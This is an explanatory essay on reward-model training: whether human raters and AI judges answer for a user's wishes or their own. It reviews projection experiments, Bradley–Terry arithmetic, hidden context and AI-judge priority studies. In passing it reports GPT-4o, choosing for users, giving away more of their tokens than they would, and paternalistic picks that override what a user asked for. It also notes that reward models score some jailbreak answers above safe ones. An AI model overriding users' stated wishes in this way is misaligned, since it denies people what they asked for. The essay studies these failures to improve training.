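| Correct answer | 20 | 49 |
| Average prediction | 24 | 32 |
| Prediction by someone who gives 0 | 13 | 22 |
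| Prediction by someone who gives 50 | 40 | 40 |

When people predicted one another, the average prediction was only four tokens too high. But a selfish participant would have guessed 13 and a generous one 40, when the right answer was 20 for both. Projection hardly affected the average because errors by selfish and generous people partly cancelled out, so a developer who checked only whether raters were right about users on average could easily miss it. The cancelling also depends on raters' tastes being as varied as those of the people they judge, and a team of former teachers would all err in the same direction.

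Predictions about the chatbot were much worse. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was far closer to what people chose for themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues tested whether people were just mixing their own choice with the chatbot's true choice. If so, the weights on the two would add up to 1, but they added up to between 0.28 and 0.60. In the formula's terms, people gave some weight to their own choices and combined them with inaccurate evidence about the chatbot. The figures for the gift of 100 tokens suggest that people who ignored their own taste would have expected the chatbot to give about 34 tokens, but it gave 49.

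Participants might have repeated their own choices as predictions just because they remembered them. To test this, the researchers asked for predictions about a decision participants hadn't made themselves, which was how much of 200 tokens to give away. Predictions still followed how generous participants had been in the other giving decisions, and were much less related to their willingness to gamble. People seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity, as well as a specific number. Similarly, the former teacher might project her general liking for kindness onto a request for help with a wedding speech, though she has never written one.

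Experience with AI made no clear difference to how much people projected onto it. Nor did spending longer on a prediction.

None of this proves that participants were irrational. Someone who knows nothing about how generous strangers are should use her own generosity as evidence, as Dawes argued. The case that participants made a mistake is a bit stronger for GPT-4o, which isn't a random member of the public, but they might reasonably have thought that a company would design a chatbot to make the choices they would make themselves. The experiment does show how far projection can go when people try to be accurate and have little information. Raters sometimes work in similar conditions, for example when a user has typed only "review my code".

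He and colleagues also modelled how projection affects users. In their model, a chatbot does what suits the average person, and each user decides whether to let it choose for them. The harm from a poor match grows with the square of the distance between the user's taste and the average. If the distance is 5, the harm is 25. But a user who projects with a weight of 0.4 thinks the distance is only 3 and the harm only 9, so they let the chatbot make decisions they should have made themselves. People with very unusual tastes can end up better off than people with mildly unusual ones, because they notice the mismatch and don't delegate.

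A programmer who assumes that the chatbot shares his taste may see no need to write "short and blunt, please". If so, projection by users makes projection by raters worse, because raters have less evidence that a user's taste differs from their own.

### Predicting someone whose choices you have seen

People may project less onto someone they have watched. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), 73 people met the same partners repeatedly and alternated between choosing and predicting. The chooser picked one of two ways to split money, for example four units for herself and one for her partner, or three each. Her partner predicted her choice and then saw it. The payoffs changed at random each round.

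Stanley and colleagues used these choices to estimate what each person cared about, and the predictions to estimate what people expected others to care about. Most choosers valued a stranger's payoff, but valued their own about nine times as much. Getting more than their partner also bothered them more than getting less did. Predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they wrongly expected getting less to bother other people more than getting more.

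If everyone had attributed their own motives to their partners, the pattern they expected would have matched the real one. So at least some people must have seen others differently from themselves, and on this point less favourably.

This result is compatible with what He and colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. A group can be wrong about others on average while its members still project their own motives onto them. Suppose everyone rates other people as two points more envious than themselves. The average prediction is then two points too high, but the most envious person still expects the most envy. To find out whether individuals project, researchers have to compare each person's expectations with that person's own motives.

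With 73 people, such a comparison would miss all but fairly strong correlations. A correlation would have to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation would have to be about 0.32 to be detected four times out of five. Each person's motives are also estimated with some error, which makes any correlation look weaker. If a study like this found no significant projection, the projection could well have been too small to detect.

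There is also good reason to expect less projection here than in He and colleagues' experiments, where participants predicted the average of many strangers' choices and got no feedback. In the repeated game, people predicted one partner's choices and saw after each round whether they were right. Stanley and colleagues found that a model in which people gradually revise their beliefs about a partner described these predictions better than the alternatives without such revision. People should give their own view less weight when they have better evidence about a person, and they probably do so at least sometimes.

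The results from Krueger and Clement's students, who clung to their own answers after hearing about 20 others, don't contradict this, because the students were estimating how a whole population behaved and could easily dismiss a few strangers as unrepresentative. A partner's own choices are much harder to dismiss when the task is to predict that partner. "Short and blunt, please" is similarly direct evidence, though it is only one sentence, and a rater rarely finds out whether she read it correctly.

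Knowing someone well isn't a complete cure, since even surrogates who mean to follow a partner's wishes can't entirely put their own aside.

### Exaggerating the difference

People's judgements seem to lean less towards their own view when they judge a group they don't belong to. Krueger and Clement describe an earlier experiment in which people overestimated how many others shared their answers when judging the general population or their own sex, but not when judging the opposite sex. This may be why many Republicans who found a comment about jailing Donald Trump offensive didn't expect Democrats to be offended by it.

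A rater who decides that a user is nothing like her may fall back on a stereotype of him. This could be made worse if she also draws stronger conclusions about people who choose differently from her, as some students did in the sandwich-board study by Ross and colleagues. After deciding whether to wear the sign, the students read short descriptions of two supposed participants, one who had agreed to wear it and one who had refused, and rated both on eight traits, such as shyness and cooperativeness. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the personality of the person who agreed than about the person who refused. By the researchers' measure, their ratings of the person who agreed were about 30% further from average. Students who had agreed judged the two about equally strongly.

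So people may treat a choice that differs from their own as a sign of an unusual character. The former teacher would never ask for bluntness, so when the programmer does, she may conclude that he is a hard man who enjoys harsh criticism, though he may only have wanted to save time. If she picks a review that calls his code an embarrassment, she has moved away from her own taste and gone past his. On the gentleness scale, her own favourite is 8 and he wants a 3, but she has predicted perhaps 1. No weight between 0 and 1 gives this answer, because the formula always puts the prediction between her own view and what the evidence suggests.

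Nobody has shown that raters overshoot in this way. Ross and colleagues measured impressions of personality, and a strong impression doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction about what someone wants.

### Choosing differently for other people

People can also depart from their own taste when they aren't mistaken about the other person. The former teacher might, for several reasons, choose a softer review for the programmer even if she liked the blunt one and knew he wanted it.

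A rater may feel responsible for what she chooses on someone else's behalf. She might risk being upset by a harsh review of her own work, but hesitate to choose one that could upset a user. Similarly, a rater who would try an untested home remedy herself might not want a chatbot to recommend it to a stranger. Feeling responsible often makes people cautious, but the cautious answer isn't always the one the user wants.

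The judge may also be less emotionally involved when deciding for someone else. For example, a doctor might compare a drug that gives slightly better odds of survival with one that avoids a lasting side effect. If he were the patient, he might dread the side effect so much that he took the second drug. When he advises someone else, he may find it easier to look only at the survival figures and recommend the first. This distance could free him from a fear that would have distorted his own choice, but it could equally lead him to ignore something his patient dreads just as much as he would.

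The doctor may not be predicting that the patient would choose the first drug when he recommends it. He can think she would probably prefer the other one and still recommend this one because he considers it better for her. Similarly, some surrogates based their decisions on what was best for the patient, so their answers are weak evidence of how well they could have predicted the patient's wishes. A rater may also be able to predict correctly what a user would choose, yet pick the response she thinks he ought to have.

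The third reason is that people have views about how others should live. GPT-4o's gifts in He and colleagues' experiment are an unusual example. When choosing on behalf of a user, the chatbot gave a stranger almost half of the user's 100 tokens, while people choosing for themselves gave about a quarter. It also gave more than people did in the three other giving decisions that both faced. Equal shares may be a good ideal, but most of these people evidently didn't want to follow it with their own money, and a user who delegated the decision would have given more than he intended.

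### Projecting ideals instead of tastes

People who choose differently for others than for themselves may still be relying on their own views. They may be projecting what they think people should want instead of what they themselves like.

A rater who smokes but wishes he didn't might compare two chatbot responses to a user who asks where to buy the cheapest cigarettes. One response lists prices, and the other leaves them out and suggests ways to quit. The rater would want the prices if he were asking, but he picks the response about quitting for the user. He has replaced his own taste with his own ideal, which nothing in the request suggests the user shares. If he could, he might remove the prices from the user's options altogether. This is paternalism, in the sense of overriding what someone wants for their own supposed good.

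The formula can describe this if we replace the rater's taste with the rater's ideal. Take another rater, who loves flattering reviews. Her own favourite level of gentleness is 9. She also believes that people ought to hear hard truths, and thinks that the right level for everyone is 2. The evidence correctly suggests that a particular user wants a 6. If she gives her own side a weight of 0.4, her prediction depends on which part of her view she projects:

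| What she projects | Her prediction | Distance from her own taste | Error about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Her taste (9) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 too gentle |
| Her ideal (2) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 too blunt |

If a researcher recorded only the rater's own taste and her prediction of what the user would endorse, the gap between them would be widest when the rater projected her ideal onto the user. The researcher might take that gap as proof that the rater was thinking about the user, but in this example her prediction is also least accurate in that case.

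Comparing raters who share a taste but not an ideal can distinguish the two kinds of projection. Suppose two raters both enjoy flattery, but one thinks it does people good and the other thinks it makes them complacent. If raters project their tastes, these two will make similar predictions about the same user. If raters project their ideals, the second will predict that the user wants blunter reviews. Comparing people who share an ideal but not a taste also helps. A smoker who wishes he could quit and a lifelong non-smoker may pick the same response about cigarettes, even though only the smoker wants cigarettes.

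Existing data on chatbots don't quite allow this test. CoVal's two rankings, by personal preference and by what would be best for the world, are a fair record of participants' tastes and ideals. But OpenAI didn't ask participants to predict what the user would want, so there is no prediction to compare with either ranking.

Dawes's argument also applies to ideals. Many smokers wish they could quit. If the rater knows nothing about how other smokers feel, his own wish to quit is a reason to think this user would approve of the response about quitting after thinking it over. So if a developer asks what users would endorse on reflection, a rater who consults his own ideals isn't necessarily making a mistake, and Dawes thought the same of the sandwich-board students.

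A judge has less chance of discovering that he is wrong about whether a user will be grateful later than about what the user wants now. A user who wants cigarette prices will complain if he doesn't get them, but someone would have to wait a month to ask whether he is grateful, and by then he has probably bought cigarettes elsewhere.

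## What does a reward model learn from the two kinds of answer?

The labels used to train a reward model record which review the rater chose in each comparison, but not which question the rater was answering. If some labels reflect the former teacher's own taste and others reflect her guess about what the programmer would want, training combines them into a single score for each review, which can favour the review she thought he didn't want.

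### From win rates to scores

Statisticians call the formula that turns scores into predicted choices the Bradley–Terry model, after the two authors who published it in 1952. The predicted chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A − r_B, so adding five points to both changes nothing. With many comparisons of the same two responses, we can also work backwards. If A wins a share *p* of them, the difference that fits best is

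r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose that a developer collects thousands of labels comparing the gentle review with the blunt one. Raters who follow their own taste pick the gentle review 80% of the time, and raters who judge on the programmer's behalf pick it 30% of the time. If the developer used only the labels given on his behalf, the gentle review would score 0.85 points lower than the blunt one. If half the labels are of each kind, the gentle review wins 55% of comparisons and scores 0.20 points higher:

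| Share of labels that record raters' own views | Comparisons the gentle review wins | Gentle score minus blunt score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |

The gentle review comes out ahead as soon as own-view labels make up more than 40% of the data. More generally, if it wins a share *p* of the own-view labels and a smaller share *q* of the others, with *p* above one half and *q* below it, the tipping point is

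(0.5 − q) / (p − q).

If only 60% of raters had liked the gentle review themselves, own-view labels would have to make up more than two thirds of the data to reverse the result. If 95% had liked it, 31% of the data would be enough.

A lead of 0.20 points corresponds to winning only 55% of the time, but it can still matter because developers use the scores to decide what the chatbot should produce. A chatbot that writes both drafts and always sends the one with the higher score will send the gentle review every time.

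Developers can unintentionally collect a mixture of the two kinds of answer. OpenAI's rule for borderline cases, for example, may have led raters to fall back on their own taste. A rater may also change how she judges during a long session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state systematically distort labels, and that the distortion persists in the reward model.

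### Errors that more raters can fix

Random mistakes do less damage than a mixture of questions. Suppose that everyone judges on the programmer's behalf but records the wrong choice 20% of the time. The gentle review then wins 38% of comparisons instead of 30%, and scores 0.49 points below the blunt review instead of 0.85. The blunt review still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below one half.

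*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter for how committed a rater is to the task. At 1 the rater follows the usual formula, and at 0 she labels at random. Values in between make her choices noisier but don't change which response she is more likely to pick. This describes carelessness reasonably well, but it can't represent a careful rater who is answering a different question.

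When raters share a lean, adding more of them can make the wrong label more likely. Suppose again that raters give their own taste a weight of 0.4 when they predict what the programmer wants. He wants a 3 on the gentleness scale, and the raters' own favourites average 7. Their predictions will average

0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.6,

which is 1.6 points too high. Suppose also that individual predictions scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 2 points, because some people misread the request in one direction and some in the other. If the developer averages the predictions, more raters reduce the scatter but leave the 1.6 points untouched.

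The blunt review scores 2 for gentleness and the gentle one scores 7, so any average above 4.5 points to the gentle review. The last column shows how often that would happen if the scatter follows a bell curve:

| Number of raters | Typical random error in their average | Shared error | Chance that the average points to the gentle review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | 52% |
| 25 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | 60% |
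| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.6 points | 69% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 points | 1.6 points | 99% |

A single rater would be almost as likely to pick the right review as the wrong one. With 2,500 raters, the developer would almost certainly get the wrong label and have a lot of data to support it.

Hiring raters with different tastes would only change which users they misjudge. If their favourites averaged 3, they would be right about this programmer, but they would predict 6.6 for a user who wants a 9. If a team gives its own taste a weight of 0.4, its predictions for two users whose wishes are 6 points apart will differ by only 3.6 points. A reward model trained on these predictions will respond too weakly when users ask for something unusual.

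### What hidden context does to the scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied such mixtures mathematically in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the question she thought she was answering.

Under their main theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters place it above the others. For a reward model, this means averaging a response's chance of beating each alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of responses, and a model that can give any response any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so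 the result describes what training tends towards.

With only two reviews, Borda count picks the one with more wins, but adding a third review can change the result. Suppose the chatbot also writes a padded review, which is the gentle one with extra compliments. This time, 60% of the labels come from raters who judge for the programmer and rank the reviews blunt, gentle, padded. The other 40% come from raters who follow their own taste and rank them gentle, padded, blunt.

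| Review | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt review beats both of the others, but the gentle one gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the padded one. So own-view labels can determine which review scores highest even when they are in the minority, depending on which other drafts the developer included.

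Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 40% actually preferred the reviews in the order gentle, blunt, padded. If they had reported this honestly, the blunt review would have averaged 80% and won. They can make the gentle review win by claiming to prefer the padded review to the blunt one. Raters may not know enough about reward models to plan this, but Treiman and her co-authors found that people change their choices when they believe an AI will learn from them.

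Another theorem shows that if hidden context adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses, the reward model ranks the responses by their average value to raters, under a mild further condition on the noise. This covers many kinds of random misreading. But any bias that raters share remains, because it is part of the average. If all the raters give gentleness too much weight when judging on the programmer's behalf, the reward model will learn to do the same.

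Comparisons also leave out how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. Suppose that 80 of every 100 students are too rich to qualify and lose one point of usefulness from reading about it, while the other 20 gain ten points each. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 1.2 points per student. If the 20 gained only two points each, mentioning it would do more harm than good. In both cases, 80% of the labels would favour the response that leaves out the grant, so the developer couldn't tell from the data which case was real. The researchers prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average value of responses from comparisons alone, however many it has.

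Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on real labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines answers to two different questions. For about half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the rest they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, they measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response that raters had judged more helpful.

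| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the harmlessness labels reduced agreement on harmless prompts by only about four points, but the combined model still scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. For most requests, the two questions probably don't conflict, or the request makes clear which one matters. Jailbreaks, however, are written so that the helpful answer is the harmful one. The conflict in the code review is worse in one respect, because raters apply both questions to the same request, and the request gives the reward model no information about which one they were answering.

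The researchers proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The range should be wide where labels conflict. In one version, the text of the conversations accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness and 77% when all were about harmlessness, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. A developer could therefore detect that the labels were mixed without a record of who answered what. Judging responses by the low end of their range also made the model more cautious. The best version favoured the harmful answer for 13.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model, though its agreement on helpfulness fell by two points.

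This method can only detect disagreement between raters. If every rater on a team is a former teacher who mistakes her own taste for the user's, their labels will agree, the range will be narrow, and the method will miss the mistake.

### What happens when developers change the wording

The 80% and 30% in the code review are invented, so we need experiments to measure how much changing the question changes the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with clips of a vehicle on a grid. They taught everyone how the game awarded points, then asked some people "Which path do you prefer?" and others a question meant to steer them towards a particular standard. Each group had nine people, and each person judged about 50 pairs of clips. In a later version, with ten people per group, the map had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place.

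| Map | New question | Standard it was meant to encourage | Choices that fit the standard, with the plain question | With the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points earned so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| With tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points so far plus future prospects | 67.8% | 69.4% |
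| With tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Only the ten-point rise in the first row is statistically significant. Even that is less certain than it looks, because the test treats several hundred choices as independent when they came from nine people in each group. The question about which path to start with had a significant effect by another measure, but it moved people towards the quality of decisions, which wasn't the standard the researchers intended.

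If asking about the user moved labels by ten points on every pair, it could reverse the majority preference only where raters were split more evenly than 60–40. But ten points is an average, and some pairs may have moved much further.

To see whether the wording of the question affected what a model learned, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to the labels and computed how the vehicle would drive under each one. On the ordinary map, both new questions led to nearly perfect driving more often than the plain question did. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. The question about decision-making seemed to help even though it hadn't measurably changed people's labels, so some of the apparent improvement may be luck.

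Their training experiment gives more reason to think raters can set their own views aside. Ten people learned to judge clips by the points earned so far, and ten others by the best final score still possible, which on that map amounts to judging the quality of decisions. Afterwards they rated how often they agreed with their standard, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for points so far and 6.3 for best possible score. Yet both groups' choices matched the standard they had learned about 75% of the time, so people apparently followed the standard they agreed with less often about as well as the other group followed theirs.

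They had an exact rule, though, and practised it with feedback. Raters can't answer "What would this user want?" with arithmetic, and they seldom learn whether they got it right.

Even labels that follow the instructions can produce a bad reward model. Driving was poor with the labels based on points so far, probably because the randomly generated clips included too few useful comparisons between a path that reached the goal and one that didn't. Adding 50 artificial labels for such pairs improved the results. Similarly, even if raters judge perfectly what users want, the reward model has little chance to learn which users want a blunt review and which want a gentle one if the developer never shows raters the two side by side.

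Rewording the item instead of the question can also change people's answers. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, participants rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The average gap between the two versions was 0.64 standard deviations, ignoring direction. Some of this gap would appear by chance in a small survey, because random differences don't cancel out when their direction is ignored.

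### Judging facts and judging violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) give the best evidence that changing the question changes the model trained on the answers. They wrote simple rules for four situations: clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in a block of flats, and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

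One group of raters said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule by counting a violation whenever a rater had ticked at least one feature. Another group read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result. For each situation, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 pictures or pieces of text.

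The fact-based method produced more violations in all four situations. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for only 3.5% of individual comments but for 37.8% of meals. Significant differences were more common among items that people found hard to judge, and reached 63% for contested meals.

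Knowing that a picture shows school food might change what a rater counts as sugary. So the researchers told another group what the judgement was for, but not what the rule was. This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could do harm. Someone could lose their home if a rater wrongly says that their dog breaks the rules, whereas wrongly calling the dog large would only misdescribe it.

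Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either factual labels or direct judgements of whether an item broke the rule, then tested them on new items that people had judged directly. In every situation, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. On average, using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding random errors to between 20% and 40% of the labels, or discarding between 50% and 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

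These comparisons suggest that labels can do a lot of harm when raters lean the same way. The two groups' labels differed by an average of about 10 points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs, counting differences in either direction. Those differences did as much harm as a much larger number of random mistakes.

Chatbot developers who write a rule against insults can likewise ask raters whether a review contains an insult or whether it breaks the rule. If raters behave like those in this study, a chatbot trained on answers to the first question will be more cautious than one trained on answers to the second. But the study trained classifiers, not reward models, and different people answered each kind of question. Balagopalan and colleagues also recruited everyone through Mechanical Turk, and other raters may behave differently.

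In both experiments, people gave their own judgement or applied a standard that the researchers supplied. Neither experiment compared answers to "Which do you prefer?" with answers to "Which would the user prefer?" No published study seems to have asked raters both questions about the same chatbot responses and trained a reward model on each set of answers.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) comes close to testing this. In the study, 100 people at a university compared an AI answer with a real answer from an online forum. They said which they would prefer to "like or endorse" and which looked more like the work of a real user. The second question tests whether they can imagine how users write, which isn't the same as knowing what users want to read.

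*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that would supply half of the missing experiment, the raters' own views. More than 3,600 people in five countries ranked chatbot responses under the heading "Personal Opinion Only" and were told to ignore what the company or others might value. To supply the other half, a researcher could show some of the same responses to similar people and ask what the person who wrote the prompt would want. A researcher could also train a reward model on each of the two rankings in OpenAI's CoVal data, but neither ranking records what the user would want.

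### How often would it matter?

Arguably, the choice of question rarely matters because most comparisons have an obviously better answer. If only one review finds the loop error, the former teacher and the programmer will both prefer that review. If 90 pairs in 100 are like this and the other ten depend on taste, a reward model that gets only those ten wrong would still agree with users 90% of the time.

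*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. Responses that were one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt were rated 3.7 points higher, and those that were one standard deviation more coherent were rated 1.6 points higher. Responses that more closely matched the participants' descriptions of themselves were rated no higher. OpenAI's unscreened raters liked InstructGPT about as much as its screened raters did, which also supports this view.

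But length was the feature most closely tied to ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Length was also the most common reason for large gaps between users and outsiders in Chu and colleagues' study. People can prefer longer answers on average even if a minority, including the programmer, strongly dislike them.

Preference datasets may also make agreement look more common than it is, because developers remove contested comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair of responses. The developers kept the three judgements that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed too much. They reasoned that such a pair was too subjective or that some raters had missed something important.

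Discarding the judgement furthest from the others is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it can also remove the only rater who thought about the user. Suppose that five people compare the two code reviews. Four choose the gentle review because they like gentle reviews. The fifth notices the words "short and blunt" and strongly prefers the blunt review. Her judgement is the furthest from the others, so the developer discards it and records a clear win for the gentle review.

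*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its developers consistently found comparisons that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context, and that even trained raters struggled to judge them with confidence. When the developers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened, but a model would plausibly pick up such cues when nothing relevant in the text explains why the labels conflict. If the raters who thought about users happened to see more reviews with bullet points, the model might learn to favour bullet points instead of brevity.

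Matters of taste may also become more important as chatbots improve. In 2022, a chatbot often misunderstood the request in one of its two drafts, so raters could choose the better one without considering whose taste to apply. If a chatbot nearly always finds the loop error, raters mostly have to choose between its drafts on length and tone.

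## Do AI judges keep a user's wishes apart from their own preferences?

Developers can also get preference labels from a language model, which is cheaper than hiring raters and can compare far more responses. The model takes the former teacher's place, reading the programmer's request and both code reviews and then picking one. It could also make her mistake and pick the review it generally favours, when the developer wants the one the programmer would choose.

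An AI judge's "own preference" here means the choice it makes when the prompt doesn't mention anyone else's wishes. A judge can have such preferences whether or not it feels anything.

### How AI feedback works

Constitutional AI is the main example of training on AI feedback. The developer writes principles, such as "respect privacy". A language model reads a request, two responses and a principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. The developer then uses these choices as preference labels, as if raters had supplied them.

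*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle for each comparison instead of weighing them all. How often a principle comes up therefore affects how much it counts. Suppose that five principles bear on the code review, two about following the user's instructions and three about kindness. If the judge faithfully applies whichever one it draws, the gentle review wins 60% of the labels and scores 0.41 points higher by the Bradley–Terry formula. Kindness then outweighs the programmer's request because the developer wrote more principles about it, even though nobody decided that it should.

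The wording of the prompt also determines whose view the judge is supposed to give:

| What the prompt asks | Whose view the verdict should match | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better, or fits this principle better? | Nobody's in particular | Compare it with the verdicts of people who apply the same principle |
| Which response would this user prefer? | The user's | Ask the user |
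| Which response would the developer approve of? | The developer's | Ask the developer's staff |

In one prompt, *EpiPersona* (2026) gives the judge a profile of the user's preferences and asks which response "the human user is more likely to prefer".

Developers can also write guidance that tells the chatbot itself to imagine someone's reaction before it answers, and what it has to predict depends on whose reaction that is. The chatbot should send the programmer three lines if the guidance says to imagine the user, but probably six paragraphs if it says to imagine a thoughtful employee of the company behind the beginners' course. In the second case, the chatbot would be right about the employee's reaction even if the longer answer annoyed the programmer.

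Imagining an employee who cares a lot about users would narrow the gap, but the chatbot would then be guessing at the employee's guess about what users want. Suppose the employee is right about users 90% of the time, the chatbot is right about the employee 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With two responses to choose from, the chatbot will be right about the user 82% of the time.

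### When the principles conflict

Written principles leave a judge a fair amount of discretion. Buyl and colleagues took pairs of responses from two datasets of human safety labels, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response, if either, better fitted each of 21 principles. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, every principle that applied favoured the same response, or none applied.

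When the principles all agreed, raters still went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which is a bit harsh because the raters hadn't been working from this list of principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. Reward models that the researchers trained on the labels went against the principles less often, in about 22% and 13% of cases, presumably because training averages out some of the raters' random errors.

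When principles conflicted, the researchers noted which one each judge's choice agreed with, and worked out an order of priority from this. They then counted how many pairs of principles a judge ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. Identical priorities would give 0%, and unrelated ones about 50%:

| Judge | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the raters' labels (from Llama-3 8B) | 14.3% | 15.9% |
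| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward model reproduced the raters' priorities fairly well. The three language models, which only had to pick the better response, mostly applied different priorities. On HH-RLHF their priorities resembled one another, with support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top. The raters had cared most about rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. So a developer who replaces raters with a language model may change the priorities reflected in the labels even if the principles stay the same.

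The raters' priorities didn't carry over to language models trained with these reward models either. Llama-3 8B ranked 69.0% of the pairs of principles in HH-RLHF differently from the raters before training and 71.2% after. But this measures how the trained model judges other responses, and the answers it writes could have changed more.

None of this shows whether a judge can follow a user's wishes. GPT-4o's results are the hardest to trust because it also supplied the verdicts on single principles. It went against unanimous principles less than 1% of the time, but its own verdicts determined when the principles were unanimous.

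### Preferences where nothing is at stake

A judge's own preferences are easier to see when there is no right answer and no user to please. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented cities. They used a language model to produce 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Each model answered every version for 200 pairs of each kind, with each pair shown in both orders.

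All five models picked the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. They also favoured baby names that were popular in 2020, and most favoured names that start with a vowel. These tendencies are odd, but they are stable enough to count as preferences.

The order of the options sometimes affected the choice more than the options themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name it saw 82% of the time. If order made no difference, this figure would be 50%, because each pair was shown twice, once in each order. A rate of 82% means that for at least 64% of pairs, the model picked whichever name came first both times.

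Blumer and colleagues found that rewording the question could strengthen or weaken a preference, often for no obvious reason. This makes it harder to compare a judge's own view with its prediction for a user. Suppose a judge picks a gentle review over a blunt one when asked "which do you prefer?" but picks the blunt one when asked "which would this user prefer?" It may have taken the user into account, or the change in wording alone may have shifted its choice. A fair test would use many versions of both questions, in both orders, and check whether answers to the two questions differ more than answers to different versions of the same question. Tests of human raters need the same kind of baseline.

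### Judging from a description of the user

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) is an early test of whether a judge can choose on behalf of a particular person. The researchers gave four models a short profile of a real person, with details such as age, country, education and religion, and asked them to predict which of two options belonged to that person. They checked the predictions against what the person had already chosen, answered or written.

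They used four datasets, but only PRISM contains people's preferences between chatbot responses. GPT-4 did best on average, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time:

| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | Correct with the profile | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which chatbot response the person scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | How the person answered a survey question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
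| Empathetic Conversation | Which of two essays about a news story the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Personal Reddit | Which of two responses the person wrote | 94.6% | – |

The paper attributes the comparison without a profile to Command R+, but the figures with a profile come from GPT-4. Personal Reddit was easy because the right response often revealed something in the profile.

On PRISM, the user's profile raised GPT-4's accuracy by only about four points. Most of its success evidently came from picking responses that people in general would like. Picking that way doesn't help a user with unusual tastes, and it is weak evidence that the judge could set a general preference aside for one person.

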